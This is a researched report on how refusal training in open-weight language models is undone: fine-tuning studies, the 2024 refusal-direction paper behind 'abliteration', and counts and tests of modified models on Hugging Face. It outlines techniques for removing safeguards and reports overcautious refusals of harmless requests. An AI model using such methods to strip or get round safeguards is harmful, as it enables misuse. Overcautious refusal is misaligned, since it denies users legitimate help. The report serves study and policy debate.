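# What followed the public release of methods for removing refusals from open AI models

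## Refusal training, open weights and what was known by early 2024

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies that turn these models into assistants usually train them to refuse requests the company judges harmful. Some companies let anyone download their models, and whoever downloads a model can alter it. Since 2023, hobbyists and researchers have altered such models so that they stop refusing.

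In April 2024, researchers reported that a small change to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, was enough to switch off refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set out the finding in full in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The researchers argued that publishing it added little risk. Assessing that claim requires knowing what people could already do in March 2024 and how much skill it took.

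### How an assistant learns to refuse

Training begins with an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. If asked a question, it may well respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. It has still learned much of what its training text contained, including chemistry and computer security.

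Developers make the assistant by fine-tuning the existing model, which means training it further on selected examples. They first use requests paired with good answers to teach it to produce similar answers. Then people compare its answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones people prefer, and the developers train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

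Models learn to refuse through the same process. According to Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023), the company trained its Llama 2 chat models using hostile prompts paired with safe answers, and a separate reward model for safety. Meta also had the model answer under a written instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it on those answers without the instruction, and the model remained cautious.

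Refusal is a tendency that training builds into a model's weights, and more training can weaken it. The software does not consult a list of forbidden topics before it answers.

### Weights on a server, weights in a file

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, refusal is one protection among several. Software can screen requests and answers, staff can look for misuse and close accounts, and the company can patch or withdraw a model that turns out badly. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can then trivially disable the filters, that no central operator sees what people ask, and that nobody can take the model back. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found excessive flattery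 and encouragement of self-harm, but it cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

Model hubs, public websites such as Hugging Face where people share models, can delete a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, rates deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

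Refusal training is the main safeguard that remains once someone has downloaded a model's weights, and that person can retrain the model. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them onerous. People want open weights because of this same freedom, which lets researchers examine a model directly, organisations keep sensitive records on their own machines, and speakers of a minority language adapt a model to it.

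### The community models of 2023

People outside the big laboratories were making models without refusals months before the main academic papers on the subject. Several groups had built assistants cheaply by fine-tuning base models, such as Meta's LLaMA, on answers collected from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the assistants learned what to refuse and how to word it. Eric Hartford, a machine-learning engineer, explained this in a May 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*. He deleted the refusals from the data, along with answers he considered biased, and trained the base model on the rest. He credited earlier work by others on an assistant called Vicuna, and he posted complete instructions.

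This route produces a new assistant that never learns to refuse, rather than removing refusals from a finished model. Its makers call the result "uncensored". "Modified model" is a more neutral term for any open-weight model that someone has deliberately rid of refusals, by whatever method. The route requires a large set of example conversations and a full training run, which took roughly a day on rented data-centre hardware in Hartford's case.

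Hartford gave four reasons for wanting such models to exist:

- ChatGPT's values looked to him like those of American popular culture with a progressive slant, and he thought every religious, political and national group should be able to have a model of its own.
- Refusals obstruct legitimate work, such as a novel with murderers in it, as well as erotic role-play and plain curiosity.
- Ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want."
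- Anyone who wants to add their own rules to a model needs one without somebody else's rules already in it.

In the same post, though, Hartford called refusals a good thing for public chatbots, and he told 404 Media (*Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, 2023) that alignment, meaning the values and limits that developers train into a model, "belongs in the hands of the service providers". That works for a charity or a film studio that hosts a chatbot for its visitors, but someone running the model alone at home has no service provider, and that is the person a refusal in an open-weight model might have stopped. A reader also pointed out a weakness in his argument about bias, asking under the post how he could identify a biased answer without applying a bias of his own.

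There was better evidence for the complaint about obstruction. Ollama, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, compared Llama 2 with a modified version in *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023). Meta's model refused to give a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo". It also refused to identify the source of the words "God created the heavens and the earth", on the grounds that a reference might offend somebody. These examples were hand-picked and don't show how often such refusals happened, but they help explain why people with no harmful purpose looked for an alternative.

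Hartford's best-known models began as an attempt to reproduce Microsoft's Orca, a model trained on worked explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4. He doubted that Microsoft would release the training data, so he and a group of volunteers rebuilt it, using some 4.5 million examples with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and filtered out the refusals. On 2 July 2023 Hartford announced the dataset and a planned series of models under the name Dolphin. The first Dolphin model card, the description that accompanies a download, warned that the model would comply even with unethical requests and advised users to add their own alignment layer before offering it as a service. Hartford told 404 Media that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing but had no control over the project.

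Filtering did not produce a fully compliant model. When 404 Media's reporter asked a Dolphin model a question about suicide, it first gave a warning and a hotline number, and answered only when the reporter insisted.

### Three papers from October 2023

Academic researchers then showed that removing refusals did not require starting again from a base model. In October 2023, three groups reported that a little fine-tuning would undo a finished assistant's safety training: Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Shadow Alignment*, 2023), and Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). The groups measured different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

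| Study | Model | Outlay | What the percentage counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Answers with the worst harm score | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion weights | 10 examples | Answers with the worst harm score | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight chat models from five organisations | 100 examples, one GPU-hour | Sensitive questions answered | 0–25.5% | 98–99.5% |
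| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights | One GPU, under $200 | Harmful requests refused | 95% | 0.6% |

A GPU is the kind of processor people use to train and run these models. The last row is the most striking because the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 was the most capable open-weight model at its release. That model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 5 afterwards. On a separate set of 520 requests, the altered model also refused 5, about one percent.

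All three groups also checked whether the altered models had kept their general ability. Those of Qi and colleagues still did well on harmless tasks, and slightly better than before on some of them. Lermen and colleagues found that the score on a broad test of academic knowledge went from 62 to 63 percent. Yang and colleagues found that the average score of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 across six tests fell from 55.8 to 55.1. They had trained it only in English, on examples that left out the categories of question in their safety test. The altered model nevertheless generally stopped refusing, even on topics far from those in the examples, and it answered sensitive questions in Chinese and French.

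Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. After they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on an ordinary set of instructions, the share of worst-scoring answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. Anyone adapting a model for a school or a shop might weaken its refusals in the same way without noticing.

Qi and colleagues' GPT-3.5 result shows that closed models were vulnerable too, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists similar results by Zhan and colleagues on another closed model's service and by Gade and colleagues on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. But a company that runs the fine-tuning can still intervene. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 answers with the worst score fell from 91.8 percent to 23.0 percent. OpenAI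 could add safe examples to every customer's fine-tuning data, but Meta has no way to do this once someone has downloaded Llama.

These numbers record whether a model answered, or how severely its answer broke a usage policy, as judged by another model. They don't measure whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm. Qi and colleagues conceded that their assessment of harm was "somewhat conceptual". Lermen and colleagues thought the scope for misusing current models was limited, but worried about later models being released in the same irreversible way.

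### What the three groups published and what they held back

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI before they published. They withheld their harmful prompts and the models' answers, partly because some answers contained what looked like working links to malicious websites. They released code, but not all the data needed to repeat the attack. They argued that the code would not make the attack much more accessible, because ordinary fine-tuning already weakened safety. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it.

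Yang and colleagues were more open, describing in their paper how they built the training examples and ran the experiments. They acknowledged a "notable risk of potential misuse" but argued that secrecy would be worse, because malicious people could then use the technique unobserved while nobody worked on countermeasures.

Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered model, the dataset and their exact methods. They warned that someone could misuse their model directly, or repeat the work and misuse the result.

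Holding back the dataset and methods probably kept little from a capable person. Yang and colleagues had shown that existing AI models could generate enough examples cheaply, and Hartford's instructions for his own method had been public since May. Withholding the model itself made more difference, because it kept a finished, almost refusal-free version of a leading open-weight model away from people who could not train one themselves and for whom instructions were much less useful.

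### What a non-expert could obtain in March 2024

Such a person did not need any of these papers, because other people had already uploaded finished models. In July 2023 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Ollama came with a Mac installer and downloaded models, such as Llama 2, with no account or waiting list. Two weeks later Ollama advertised several modified models, each available through a single typed command. One was a version of Llama 2 that George Sung and Jarrad Hope had made by following Hartford's post. Ollama lists its smaller size as needing about 8 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

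Larger models were circulating as copies compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers. *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*, a 2023 download page, offered one of his early models in that form. Uncensored versions of new models also followed soon after their release. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral model on 8 December 2023, and Hartford began training a Dolphin version the next day. In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b* he described the result as smart, good at coding and uncensored, and explained how to run it on a Mac through desktop applications.

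By March 2024, anyone with a decent computer could privately run a free chatbot that answered most of what commercial assistants declined. The answers were often not very good. In Ollama's own comparison, Llama 2 refused to explain how to make Tylenol, while the modified version wrongly suggested mixing the active ingredient with aspirin, caffeine and an antihistamine. Modified models also still refused some requests. A user complained under Hartford's post that the Mixtral version had declined a request about killing someone.

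Non-experts could not choose which model had its refusals removed, because doing it themselves still took training examples, access to a GPU and some technical skill. They had to wait for someone else to modify the model they wanted and upload it. The computing needed was falling fast, from tens of GPU-hours in 2023 to minutes by July 2024, according to *Badllama 3* (2024).

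## The 2024 publication and the reasons given for it

Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their colleagues made removing refusals even cheaper while trying to find out how refusal works. They worked on the question in the winter of 2023–24 under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity.

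Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) posted a preview of their finding, titled *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 27 April. The full paper followed on 17 June and later appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The two texts describe the same discovery, but their defences of publishing it are worded differently.

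### One pattern behind many refusals

The group first looked for a circuit, the set of model components that work together to produce refusals. They traced a rough outline of one but learned little from it. They then tried the coarser idea that many different harmful requests might set off one common signal, which puts the model into a refusing mode.

As a model processes text, its internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. A direction is a pattern across that list that can be strong, weak or absent, a bit like the bass in a piece of music. Other researchers had already found directions that track concepts and used them to steer what models write.

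Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning, on the grounds that this "would be unethical and potentially harmful". It also refused to explain why gamification matters in education, and warned that gamification can be addictive.

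The researchers needed both results. If they had only shown that suppressing the direction prevents refusals, it might have been just one of several things a refusal depends on. Strengthening it produced refusals even to harmless requests, so the direction is also nearly enough to cause a refusal by itself.

The researchers could suppress the direction while a model was running or make the change permanent by altering the weights, and the two methods were equivalent. The permanent method matters more for what happened later because one person can upload altered weights for everyone else to use.

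The researchers acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete. They did not know how a model gets from the words of a harmful request to the refusal direction, or from that direction to the words of a refusal. They chose the name "refusal direction" for convenience and acknowledged that it might represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for.

One reader asked whether models have such a direction before anyone trains them to refuse. A member of the group replied that, on preliminary evidence, base models already learn some feature for harmfulness, and safety training builds on it. If so, that would help explain why refusal is so easy to undo. Training would have added only a fairly thin connection to the existing feature, and breaking that connection would leave the rest of the model largely unchanged.

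People had already discovered that a model can be made to answer a request it would otherwise refuse by adding certain strings of near-gibberish to the end. Arditi and colleagues also found that these strings suppress the same direction.

### What the tests measured

The paper's main tests used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware, privacy and physical harm. The researchers scored each answer in two ways, by searching it for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by having Llama Guard 2, Meta's content classifier, judge whether it was unsafe.

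Using both scores was sensible. The phrase search alone would count a broken model that repeats one word forever as a success, because its output contains no apology. Llama Guard would rate the same output as safe, which reveals the failure. Suppressing the direction made refusals rare, but one reader of the forum post calculated that 2 to 7 percent of them remained and asked whether those had some other cause.

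Neither score measures whether an answer is correct or whether it would give anyone uplift, meaning help beyond what ordinary public sources provide. The forum post includes Gemma 7B's answer to a request for bomb-making instructions, an example the researchers labelled as cherry-picked. The answer counts as a complete success on both scores, but it is a list of parts too general for anyone to build anything from. The results are therefore good evidence about refusal but weak evidence about danger, as were those of the 2023 fine-tuning studies.

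Readers of the post wanted to know what else the change had done to the models. One ran a quick check of how well a modified copy of Llama 3 8B predicted ordinary text. The modified copy scored 9.2 and the original 9.8, where lower is better. The lower score may not mean the change improved the model, because the copy of the original was more heavily compressed, and another reader pointed out that compression hurts Llama 3 8B more than most models. The check could rule out severe damage, but little else.

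The paper included the proper measurements Arditi had promised. On most benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge and school mathematics, the altered models scored almost the same as the originals. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to lead a model to repeat popular falsehoods, on which scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues suggested that these questions are close to subjects that models tend to refuse, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

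That is plausible, and it also means the change was slightly less precise than the paper's word "surgically" implies. Whatever makes a model refuse a harmful request seems to overlap a little with whatever makes it decline to endorse a myth. A modified model would be slightly more likely to accept false claims, though someone using it for ordinary purposes would probably never notice.

The group warned in April 2024 that its finding might not hold for future models, which would be larger and might be trained differently. Later experience with larger models has been less reassuring about quality. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that removing refusals can measurably degrade performance and describes the outcome for the most capable models as uncertain.

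Arditi and colleagues put the cost of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. Lermen and colleagues had needed up to $200 for a model of that size the year before. The newer method also involved no further training, so nobody had to assemble a set of harmful questions and answers for a model to learn from. The $5 excludes the time and skill needed to work out what to do, but the group had reduced those too, because its forum post included working demonstration code.

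### From no new risks to a slightly lower bar

In the April post, the group wrote, "We do not believe this introduces any new risks". The group's reasons, given in a section on ethics, were that fine-tuning could already undo safety training cheaply and that, for every chat model in the study, the developer had also released the base model, which has no refusals to remove.

The reason about base models is the weaker of the two, because a person who wants answers from a base model must first turn it into an assistant, as Hartford had done. An altered chat model is already an assistant, which makes a big difference to a non-expert.

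The argument from fine-tuning is better, but the group weakened it in the same passage by calling its own method "even simpler and cheaper". A simpler method adds no risk only if the people who pose the risk are determined enough to use the harder one, in which case it just saves them a little time. If risk also depends on how many people remove refusals, how many models they do it to, and how soon after release they do it, then an easier method adds some risk.

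In the ethics statement of the paper's last revision, from October 2024, Arditi and colleagues still pointed to fine-tuning as another way to remove refusals from open-weight models, but conceded that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for doing so. They maintained that the method did not substantially change the risk profile of releasing such models.

The group went from claiming no effect to claiming a small one. It also changed the question it was answering. In April it was judging what its own disclosure added, while in the paper it was judging whether the disclosure altered the case for or against releasing open weights at all. If the safeguards were already worthless against anyone who tried to remove them, a method could make a real difference to the number of modified models in circulation and still leave that case roughly unchanged. The paper's wording is therefore easier to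 defend.

The ethics statement also contains a forecast that the April post lacked. Arditi and colleagues judged the risk of misuse from existing models to be relatively low, but thought it could become significant in the near future as capabilities advanced. Their assessment supports the view that publishing in 2024 did little immediate harm. But nobody can withdraw a published method, and if it keeps working, people will be able to use it on the more capable later models that the forecast concerns.

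Taken together, the two texts make four claims that later events can test:

1. Removing refusals from an open-weight model was already cheap, and this was widely known.
2. Publishing an easier method would not substantially change the risk of releasing open-weight models.
3. The risk of misuse from the models of 2024 was relatively low but could become significant as models improved.
4. Showing how fragile the safeguards were would inform decisions about policy and about releasing more powerful models, and would encourage research into sturdier safeguards.

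The record up to March 2024 supports the claim that removing refusals was cheap, at least for people with some technical skill. It doesn't establish the claim about risk. The group moves quickly from the first claim to the second, but that step depends on an assumption about what was holding people back. If would-be misusers lacked only a finished model to download, one skilled volunteer per model was enough to supply them, and volunteers already existed. If the effort involved was limiting the volunteers, an easier method would lead to more modified models, covering more of the models that people wanted. Nanda later changed his mind about how much demand there was for an easier method, but not about whether modified models would have existed without it.

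The claimed benefit presents a similar difficulty. Arditi and colleagues called their result "an additional data point" on the brittleness of safety training, and three other groups had made the same point six months earlier. If that earlier work meant that the paper added little new risk, it also meant that the paper gave little new warning. The paper did add an explanation, which gave researchers a specific weakness to examine and perhaps repair.

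### Whether refusals matter for safety

The forum post drew 87 comments. One of the first expressed disappointment that researchers who worry about AI catastrophes were treating refusals as a matter of safety. The commenter argued that doing what the user asks "is not unaligned behavior" and at most conflicts with what the commenter called corporate censorship policies. On this view, the group had removed something of little value, and robust refusals would be of interest mainly as proof that developers can make a trained behaviour hard to remove.

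Nanda agreed with much of this. He replied that the project was interpretability work and that the group was not strongly claiming that refusals were an important safety problem. He thought much of the corporate censorship was "dumb" and did not care whether GPT-4 used rude words. He also didn't think refusals had much to do with the danger that worried him most, a model that deceives the people training it. But he thought refusals mattered for limiting misuse. He expected models to eventually be able to help terrorists make better biological weapons, though he didn't think any could yet, and he wanted such models to be as hard to trick as possible.

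Nanda was talking about models that stay on a company's servers, which his group's method does not threaten directly. His argument is less reassuring for an equally capable open-weight model, because its refusals would protect nobody from a person willing to remove them. Another commenter concluded that if a model could materially help someone design a biological weapon, its developer should not train it, or should destroy it on finding out, and should certainly not release it with some mitigations and hope that nobody would get around them.

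Others gave reasons for refusal unrelated to offensive content. A model that browses the web may find hidden text telling it to send its owner's private data to a stranger, and it should refuse. A system with real responsibilities must also be able to refuse orders from people who lack the authority to give them. In these cases refusal serves the user or the operator, so the complaint about censorship does not apply. A person who removes refusals to avoid lectures about spicy mayonnaise may lose this protection too. However, the group tested its altered models on harmful questions and not on planted instructions, so its results do not show how much of the protection is lost.

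### Whether it was better than fine-tuning

A second argument in the comments was about whether the method was any good. It began with a common worry in interpretability, that researchers find patterns that look meaningful but turn out to be useless. Nanda presented the work as a check against this, arguing that an understanding of a model's insides is more likely to be real if it lets you do something practical. One sceptic was unmoved because the group had not compared its method with well-tuned alternatives, and doubted that anyone who only wanted to remove refusals would choose it.

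Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, thought this asked for too much, because the group had picked its target from a short list of things that matter in practice, which is harder than searching a model until something interpretable turns up. He accepted that the group had not yet beaten good alternatives. Nanda considered a way of removing guardrails with less computing power a real result, "albeit the opposite of useful", but he wanted more benchmarking before claiming with confidence that the method needed less. He did not think it could do anything that fine-tuning could not, and expected it to be the better choice mostly for people with little computing power.

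Supporters of the method answered from experience. One wrote that fine-tuning can be expensive and a nuisance. Another said that people had been enthusiastic about a modified Llama 3, and asked why they would be if they already had something better. The sceptic called this a very reasonable criticism. Nanda cited Simon Lermen, who had co-written one of the 2023 fine-tuning studies and so did not need an alternative. Lermen had still used the new method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to produce data for safety testing, although Arditi helped him.

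These are anecdotes, and fine-tuning soon became much faster, as *Badllama 3* showed. The two approaches ended up costing about the same. The lasting difference was convenience. The sceptic mostly overlooks this by asking about the best possible technique, which most people who alter models at home are not looking for.

The argument was also awkward for the group, because its members had to stress how easy the method was when defending the work as science, but say that this ease made hardly any difference when defending its publication. Nanda said one of the main selling points was that "you can jailbreak a 70B model in minutes". The two claims can both be true if ease matters to researchers but not to people with bad intentions. The discussion contains no evidence on that point, and the group had not collected any.

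### Adoption and a new name

People took up the method quickly. Meta had released Llama 3 on 18 April, nine days before the forum post, and readers were soon discussing and testing a modified version in the comments. On 2 May, a question-and-answer piece about SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models, linked to the post. The link is a small sign that the finding reached people arguing about policy, but it is weak evidence of influence. On 11 May, another forum post described applying the method to a Llama 3 agent, a model set up to carry out tasks in several steps.

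Hobbyists took the method further than the researchers had, and by the middle of 2024 they were calling it "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". CTC Sentinel gives the same derivation. Ablation means removing or disabling part of a system to see what changes, and the researchers had used the term for suppressing the refusal direction. Envisioning, in its technology glossary, dates wide interest in the technique to public demonstrations in 2024 on models such as Llama 3, and lists creative writing and security testing among its legitimate uses.

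Researchers have since taken up the word too. *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, a 2026 paper on defences, uses it and describes the technique as a prominent safety concern. Hobbyists put "abliterated" in the names of the models they uploaded, so that anyone looking for a chatbot that would not refuse could search for that word.

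## Modified models on public hubs, mid-2024 to autumn 2025

The labels that helped users find modified models also made it possible to count them. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) wrote a program that searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts.

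The modified models made up about 0.4 percent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face by then. They had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Growth and model families

People uploaded modified models at an increasing rate, with the sharpest rise in the second half of 2024 and a slowdown by the summer of 2025. Sokhansanj noticed that jumps in uploads tended to follow the release of important new open-weight models, and attributed the slowdown to fewer such releases. The sharpest rise also came just after hobbyists took up abliteration, but the study doesn't divide the growth by method, so it can't show how much abliteration contributed.

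The study's preprint gives repository counts for the main model families. About two-fifths of those repositories date from the last six months or so.

| Family (developer) | Up to February 2025 | March to early September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 3,004 (65.7%) | 1,405 (45.0%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 759 (16.6%) | 1,001 (32.1%) |
| Gemma (Google) | 194 (4.2%) | 372 (11.9%) |
| Mistral (Mistral) | 168 (3.7%) | 104 (3.3%) |
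| Phi (Microsoft) | 158 (3.5%) | 44 (1.4%) |
| Other | 287 (6.3%) | 196 (6.3%) |

Sokhansanj suggests that Qwen gained because it handles many languages and is well documented, and Gemma because Google offers it in several sizes. A simpler explanation is that people modify whatever is popular, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) explains Qwen's rise this way. Sokhansanj also wonders whether Phi declined because its refusals are harder to remove, but the study did not test a modified Phi, and perhaps few people wanted one.

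The most common model size was about 8 billion weights, with roughly 1,750 repositories. A model of that size typically takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. More than half of all the repositories, 4,609, held files in GGUF, a format made for running models on ordinary computers. Someone with a decent home machine could therefore run most of what people uploaded.

### A few accounts serve most downloads

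Twenty accounts served 85.8 percent of the recorded downloads, and five served 60.6 percent. The busiest account had 1,593 repositories and 21.5 percent of downloads. The study's abstract attributes the 60 percent to the top 5 percent of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the results show that the figure is for the top five accounts.

Sokhansanj infers that making reliable modified models takes expertise and that users go to uploaders with a reputation. This may be right, but 10a Labs classes the busiest account as a redistributor, which repackages other people's modified models. The download figures are therefore better evidence of who distributes these models than of how many people can make them.

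Sokhansanj also concludes that people mostly download full-size models, because compressed versions made up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.76 million downloads the study also recorded for all GGUF files and the 9.2 million for the busiest account, which specializes in compressed copies. Sokhansanj had to set aside a third of the repositories because their format was unclear, and they probably account for many of the missing downloads. Laptop owners need the compressed copies, so the study may considerably understate how much ordinary users download.

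### How often modified models comply

A word in a model's name doesn't prove that the model has stopped refusing, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2 percent.

These figures come from the journal version. The preprint reported 74.1 and 18.8 percent, using a different AI model to grade the answers. Before journal publication, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared five AI graders' results with those labels. In judging whether a model had complied, the preprint's grader matched the labels 89.0 percent of the time and GPT-5 matched them 99.7 percent of the time. The journal version uses GPT-5's grades, so its figures are more reliable.

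The requests classed as "unsafe" varied widely. One was for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Nearly half concerned Chinese regulation, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, which is a problem under Chinese rules but not in most other places. The political requests don't explain the overall result, because compliance with direct requests for harmful instructions, including the phishing script, rose from practically zero to more than 75 percent.

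Most of the 20 modified models had no unmodified counterpart in the test, so the two averages are not a before-and-after comparison. One of the five unmodified models, made by DeepSeek, complied with 39 percent of requests, while the other four averaged about 14 percent. The selection also favoured large and recent models. The smallest modified model had about 14 billion weights, so the test did not include the most common size. Within the range tested, size made no consistent difference.

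Sokhansanj counted vague answers as compliant and did not check whether the answers would work. Like the tests of 2023 and 2024, this one therefore measures refusal, not uplift. The models failed to comply with a fifth of the requests. Most of these failures were real refusals, since about 3 percent of the models' answers were empty or nonsensical, which Sokhansanj also counted as non-compliance.

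### Why the counts disagree

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, about a third more than Sokhansanj, although its data were two months older. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted.

Lin and colleagues were studying cybercrime and included any model without adequate safeguards, whether or not someone had removed those safeguards. Five of the ten most downloaded models on their list (Mistral-7B-v0.1, GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo) are base models, which have no refusals to remove. GPT-J was on Hugging Face by March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Two others in the top ten are chat models that Mistral itself released.

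Those five unmodified base models had about 50 million downloads between them, more than all 8,608 of Sokhansanj's repositories together. The average that Lin and colleagues report implies about 179 million downloads for their whole list, so the five account for more than a quarter of the total. The number of models may also be too high. Their software judged a model partly by the models and data it came from, so if a base model was labelled "uncensored", models derived from it could get the same label.

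A broad definition suits a study of what criminals could use, since a skilled criminal can work with a base model, but it is the wrong definition for measuring how widely refusal removal has spread.

Sokhansanj's count has a different problem, its reliance on keywords such as "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed". A model made for fantasy roleplay may still refuse many requests, and the study kept ambiguous cases. The search also misses modified models whose uploaders didn't advertise the change. When Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on models they had already labelled, it was right about 74 percent of the time. Many of their uncensored examples came from models tagged "uncensored", so keywords may miss more in practice. When 10a Labs ran its own keyword search, its classifier rejected 30.3 percent of the results as false positives.

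Repository counts exceed the number of distinct models because every repackaged copy gets its own repository. 10a Labs found more than twice as many repackaged copies as originals. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models in general, excludes these copies from its count of derivatives for this reason. Subtracting the 4,609 repositories with GGUF files from Sokhansanj's total leaves about 4,000, some of which will be duplicates or false hits. The number of distinct modified models in September 2025 was probably in the low thousands.

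Download counts are even harder to interpret. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only check a file's details. A person who copies a whole repository of GGUF files adds one download for each file. According to *The ATOM Report*, automated testing and bots also inflate the counts, especially for small models. Someone who rents a fresh cloud machine every day may download the same model every day.

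Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, though this was rare for modified models in 2025. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to models. Hugging Face's counts also leave out downloads from other sites, such as Ollama's library. The public figures are rougher than Hugging Face's internal data, which has duplicates removed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used the internal data to study the hub as a whole.

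The 43.1 million downloads could have come from a few million users or far fewer, and nobody outside Hugging Face can tell. Comparisons of downloads between models are more reliable than totals. *The ATOM Report* found that download counts, despite their faults, closely track the other available measures of use.

### What a modified model loses

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that their method had minimal effect on other abilities, apart from a consistent drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Later tests of general knowledge mostly support this. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared six models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, before and after suppressing the refusal direction. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, one model lost 2.1 points and the rest moved by less than one. Removing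 a random direction had about as small an effect.

Researchers usually modify the models in such tests themselves and may do it more carefully than a hobbyist. A 2026 test instead used a modified copy of Qwen3.5-27B that people had already downloaded about 216,000 times and whose maker called the work crude. The copy scored 83.8 percent on MMLU, against 84.4 for the original. On TruthfulQA it scored 34.5 percent against the original's 40.3 under one way of scoring, and 51.4 against 58.3 under another. The results show what a user would get, but not how much of the decline came from crude workmanship and how much from the method of removing refusals.

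*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports almost the same pattern for another modified model, whose score fell by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA and changed by no more than one point on three other tests. The weakness that Arditi and colleagues noticed evidently persisted two years later.

The effect on mathematics is less predictable. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested modified models on school maths problems. The change in score ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the model and the software used to modify it. The largest loss was more than a quarter of that model's original score. Only a few of the models had baseline scores, so this range is little guide to the typical loss, but it does show that a careless modification can do real damage. Maths scores are vulnerable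 because each problem takes several steps and one mistake spoils the answer.

Removing refusals may also weaken newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that four such models generally did worse on harmless maths, science and logic tests after the refusal direction was removed. The 2024 paper's reassuring results may not carry over to these models, because it studied older chat models that didn't write out their reasoning first.

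All of these tests have right answers. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examines whether removing refusals also changes a model's judgements when there is no right answer to find. Fafuła had models play the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Short-term share price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect inclination, not skill.

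The experiment compared Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with modified copies of each, both by the same uploader. Every model received the same news and analysis for 18 weeks and made each decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused the task, so any change in the modified copies had to be a side effect of removing refusals.

| Change after modification | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
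|---|---|---|
| Bets that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
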